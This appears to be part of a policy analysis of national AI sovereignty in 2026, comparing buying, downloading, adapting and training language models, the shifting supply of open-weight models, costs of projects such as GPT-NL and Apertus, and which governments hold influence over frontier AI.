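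The index includes some projects that are not yet running, and 40 per cent of its countries back only one project each. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 per cent of the disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two thirds. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent.

### The supply of models to build on

A government that adapts an open-weight model can keep its copy for good, but it relies on someone else to publish a better one later. In the spring of 2026, future open releases looked less certain. Meta, which had supplied the most popular base model, launched Muse Spark in April without publishing the weights. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form, after Meta had rated its chemical and biological abilities as high risk in internal tests.

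Alibaba and Z.ai also kept new models closed that spring. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributed this to limited funding. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and the Chinese government praised open source but gave it little money. Thorbecke, in *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, expected the retreat to be limited because free models had won Chinese companies users around the world and made it harder for American rivals to charge for theirs. Qwen accounted for more than half of all open-model downloads.

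Alibaba's later decisions support both views. On 3 August it released Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Four days later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that the company wanted a share of large commercial users' revenue. National projects usually pass on the licence of their base model, so such a charge could also apply to companies that use a national model. In November Alibaba launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

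American companies have since filled much of the gap. Meta published Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, in August, and Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion, on 15 October. The larger model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), an AFP report, so a town hall could own the hardware. But Meta had launched a stronger closed model the same week, and TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed.

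Reflection AI, a start-up that Nvidia backs, released Beam in October. It has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that the company also published its methods for post-training, which would help a team adapting the model. Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) compares the scores:

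| Test | Beam | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (command-line work) | 80.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 44.4 | 44.0 | Not given | 74.2 |

On these tests, a government that avoids Chinese models gives up some quality. Free models like Beam are also expensive to keep supplying. Beam's reinforcement learning alone used about 10,500 chips for four weeks, or 7 million GPU-hours, more than the main training run of Apertus 70B. Reflection has signed computing deals worth billions of dollars, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*, and its investors will eventually want a return.

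Nvidia has a more durable reason to give models away, since everyone who runs one needs chips. In March it formed a coalition with Mistral, Reflection, India's Sarvam and five other companies to build open models. NVIDIA (2026) announced that Mistral would co-develop the first model and that it would be trained on Nvidia's cloud service. That model, Nemotron 4 Super, is due in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*.

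Counting Mistral's Large 4, governments had more strong open models to choose from in late 2026 than Chavez feared they would when he wrote his analysis. But the supply of these models still depends on the plans of about a dozen companies, several of which now publish their second-best model.

### Which dependence each method removes

| Method | Can a foreign government cut it off overnight? | Who chose most of the training text? | Who makes the next version? |
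|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access to a closed model | Yes | The foreign company | The foreign company |
| Run a downloaded model on local machines | No | The foreign company | The foreign company, if it still publishes weights |
| Adapt a downloaded model | No | The foreign company | The national team, but a new base comes from abroad |
| Train from scratch on a public supercomputer | No | The national team | The national team |

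None of the four removes the need for foreign chips. Nvidia supplies 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and American companies appear in most of them. The Swiss, Dutch and Korean teams all trained on American-designed chips. CNAS concludes that a country which builds national data centres to escape American cloud companies only comes to depend on a different layer of American technology.

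That is true, but the two kinds of dependence differ in how quickly they can hurt. If the US government stopped chip exports to Switzerland tomorrow, the chips in the Alps supercomputer would still work. The Swiss would have trouble replacing them over the next several years, as Chinese companies have had, but Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare.

A country can also depend on a foreign company to run its computers. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud" keeps government data in the emirate and runs on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, but the American company Oracle operates it. A US order could reach Oracle as quickly as it reached Anthropic.

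### Securing access by contract

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments choosing between these methods, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), some of them from the teams behind SEA-LION and Apertus, note that buying by the token is fastest and needs almost no hardware, but ties the government to the provider and sends its data outside the government. A government can reduce the data risk by paying for a private copy of the model in a data centre it has approved, or by keeping its documents in its own database and letting a bought model answer questions about them. A Singaporean skills agency uses the database method to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

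Neither arrangement would have helped in June if the model was Fable. Customers who bought Fable through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access too, and Anthropic had to restore it. American law also lets the authorities demand data from companies headquartered in the United States, and Chatham House names this as a reason middle-sized countries are turning to local clouds and open models.

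The Decoder reports that some European researchers think it is too late to compete and would rather secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract with Anthropic could at most have brought compensation, because the company had to obey its government. A treaty with the United States could do more, such as requiring notice before a cut-off. American companies would also benefit, since customers who expect to be cut off look elsewhere. CNAS therefore advises the US government to make access "more predictable, transparent, and reliable". But a treaty would probably have an exception for national security, which was the reason the government gave in June.

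Buying from several companies protects against the failure of one of them, but it protects against a government cutting off access only if the companies are in different countries.

### Adapting open weights

The strongest evidence for adapting existing weights comes from the private sector. Thomson Reuters worked with Imperial College London to turn Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, into a model for legal, tax and news work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report in *Thomson* that fewer than 40 engineers and scientists did this in three months with at most 368 Nvidia chips. The final training run cost less than $450,000.

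They changed all the model's weights, taking special care that it kept its old skills while learning new ones. The new model averaged 78.5 on their tests, compared with 73.0 for Qwen3.5, 75.7 for Kimi K3 and 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8. Thomson Reuters chose the tests, many of which concern law and tax. On programming, the new model scored 39.9, slightly worse than the 43.9 of the model it came from.

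Qwen3.5 scored 51.5 on a test of political neutrality and the adapted model scored 97.3, a result that matters particularly to a government that hesitates to use a Chinese model. Further training can apparently change much of what a model says about politics, but it cannot reveal what else the original developer put in. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control over the text used to train Qwen.

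The $450,000 is also misleading as a budget because it covers only the last step. Chen and colleagues put the total at about $40 million, including staff, experiments, legal experts and suppliers. That is roughly two and a half times what the Dutch state has spent on GPT-NL. They expect to reuse most of that work, so a second model should be cheaper. A government that copied only the last step would need a team that already knew how to do the rest.

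### A modest model as a fallback

Some governments might accept a weaker model if it is always available. If they lost access to a better foreign service, officials would use the weaker model to summarise documents, translate and draft letters until access returned. CNAS describes this choice as "accepting diminished capability for domestic control".

Such a fallback is cheap. The two data-centre chips that Apertus 70B needs cost about $60,000.

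But a ministry that only wants a fallback in case June's events recur could download a foreign model and store it on its own machines. DeepSeek's V4-Flash fits on the same two chips and is much stronger, and Meta's Muse Spark Open is another option. Building a model is worthwhile if the ministry also wants to know what text the model was trained on, needs it to work in a language that foreign developers neglect, or is not allowed to use Chinese models and distrusts American ones.

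Either way, the fallback has to be in use before an emergency. Software that depends on Fable will not work properly with another model until someone has tested and adjusted it, and a civil servant who has never opened the national tool will probably use a free foreign chatbot instead.

### A joint public laboratory

After the suspension, some Europeans called for a much larger joint effort. Fortune describes a proposal for the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Supporters of a shared public laboratory often call it an "Airbus for AI". French and German companies founded Airbus, the aircraft maker, in 1970 with their governments' backing because neither country could compete alone with the American manufacturers.

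Europe already has small versions of this, such as OpenEuroLLM. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and the software company SAP to provide AI for public offices from European data centres, under a board of Europeans. The partnership uses an existing private developer instead of a new laboratory.

Pooling would make the biggest difference to computing power. At the speed the Apertus team reached, all the chips in Alps would take about five weeks to match the estimated pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Alps, an existing public machine, could therefore train a model of that size if climate researchers and all its other users gave it up for that time. But if Epoch AI's growth trend has held, the largest training run of mid-2026 used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take Alps more than 23 years. One of the EU's planned gigafactories,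 with 100,000 chips of the same speed, would need two and a half years. Newer chips would be faster, but the leaders' training runs will also have grown by then.

A joint laboratory could therefore aim to stay a year or so behind the frontier, as the best Chinese developers have done with fewer resources. That would be a large improvement on today's national models. The laboratory would still need researchers whom American companies pay far more, and the member states would have to agree on where to put the machines, which languages come first and whether to use text from the open web. The Dutch and Swiss teams already disagree about using open-web text.

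The comparison with Airbus also fails because an airliner can sell for decades after its design is finished, so governments could wait years for their money back. A language model is out of date within a year, and a laboratory that publishes the weights has little to sell. Such a laboratory would need a permanent budget, much as CERN, the European physics laboratory, does.

### Dropping the race

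A country could also stop training models and spend the money on using them. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as the capacity to make independent decisions about AI, which does not require self-sufficiency. By that definition, a country with a few good engineers running a downloaded model on its own servers may be more sovereign than one with a weak, unused national model.

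Using open-weight models is probably the best choice for most small countries whose languages the large models handle well, but it depends on other people continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, the country would still have the last model it downloaded but nobody who knew how to train a successor. Lu and colleagues suggest that a government buy first, train people in the meantime, and build later. This is harder in practice, because a finance ministry that is happy with the bought model may see no reason to pay for building one.

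Countries with neglected languages have less freedom to stop building their own models. Commercial models often do badly in languages with little text online, and Lu and colleagues give this as the reason for building SEA-LION, whose languages include Burmese, Khmer and Lao. But adapting a foreign model may be enough for these countries too, as it was for the later versions of SEA-LION.

### Are national models weak and unused?

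Critics say that governments are paying for models that nobody needs, and they are right that the models are weak. CNAS finds that all of these models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, and GPT-NL scored poorly on Dutch tests even compared with other small models.

A model's weakness matters less for narrow tasks. Ticino's adapted version of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS, though this is evidence from only one canton. On the German MÖVE benchmark, model size was a poor predictor of quality for summaries and similar office tasks.

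Evidence of wider use is thin. The CNAS index records each project's budget, technical details and whether it is running, but not how many people use the model. Most of GPT-NL's first customers were in state-financed pilots, and nobody has a reliable count of Apertus's users. Use is hard to count partly because 43 of the 50 model projects in the index's first edition had published weights in some form or planned to, and some use of published models is never recorded. But heavy use normally produces other evidence, such as complaints when a model breaks, and there is little of that.

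A national model cannot compete with a bought one on price. The €13.5 million that the Dutch state has put into GPT-NL would pay for a year of Claude Fable for about 70,000 officials, at the 20 short requests a day assumed earlier, or about 13,000 if the model reasoned at length before each answer. For short answers, the same money would pay for Kimi K3.1 Pro for four times as many officials.

Defenders of national models therefore have to show benefits that a cost comparison leaves out. One is insurance against losing access to foreign models, but a downloaded foreign model provides most of that for less. The stronger arguments are that a country gets training text it can account for, better coverage of its own languages, and engineers who know how to build such systems. Apertus offers all three. GPT-NL offers the first and third, but its makers still have to show that its Dutch is good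 enough for people to choose it. Few national projects publish their monthly user numbers and cost per request, and it would help if all of them did.

### Who has a say over the strongest models

Many governments also want influence over how others build AI. In the June episode, the US government had that influence because Anthropic is an American company. Within 18 days, it got Anthropic to change its safeguards and promise early access to future models. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft the standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which may decide when a government acts against a model. Anthropic hopes its work with the government and industry will become a template for global coordination, but other countries had no part in negotiating it.

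Britain has a smaller say, which comes from its testing expertise rather than from a national model. AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch because its staff can find weaknesses that companies want to know about. Either the companies or the US government can end such access, and the June order, as worded, barred British testers along with everyone else.

The EU relies on the size of its market. The Commission's powers under the AI Act cover Anthropic and DeepSeek whether or not Europe has a comparable model of its own. These powers let it block a model, but they don't help it keep access to one. A threat to ban Fable would have been pointless in June, when Europeans wanted it back.

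A national model adds to a country's influence mainly by giving it people who have trained one. They can judge whether a developer's account of its compute or data is plausible, and can examine published weights without anyone's permission. The Swiss team behind Apertus and the Singaporean team behind SEA-LION have such people, while a country that only buys access may have to hire consultants or take the company's word. But neither model gives its government any right to inspect a closed one.

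Influence over an international agreement on the most powerful systems would probably depend more on chips than on models. CNAS estimates that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, so an agreement to limit training would have little effect without them. Other countries have influence if the two need something from them, such as a site for data centres or a part of the supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides where ASML may sell those machines, which probably gives it more influence with the United States and China than GPT-NL ever will.
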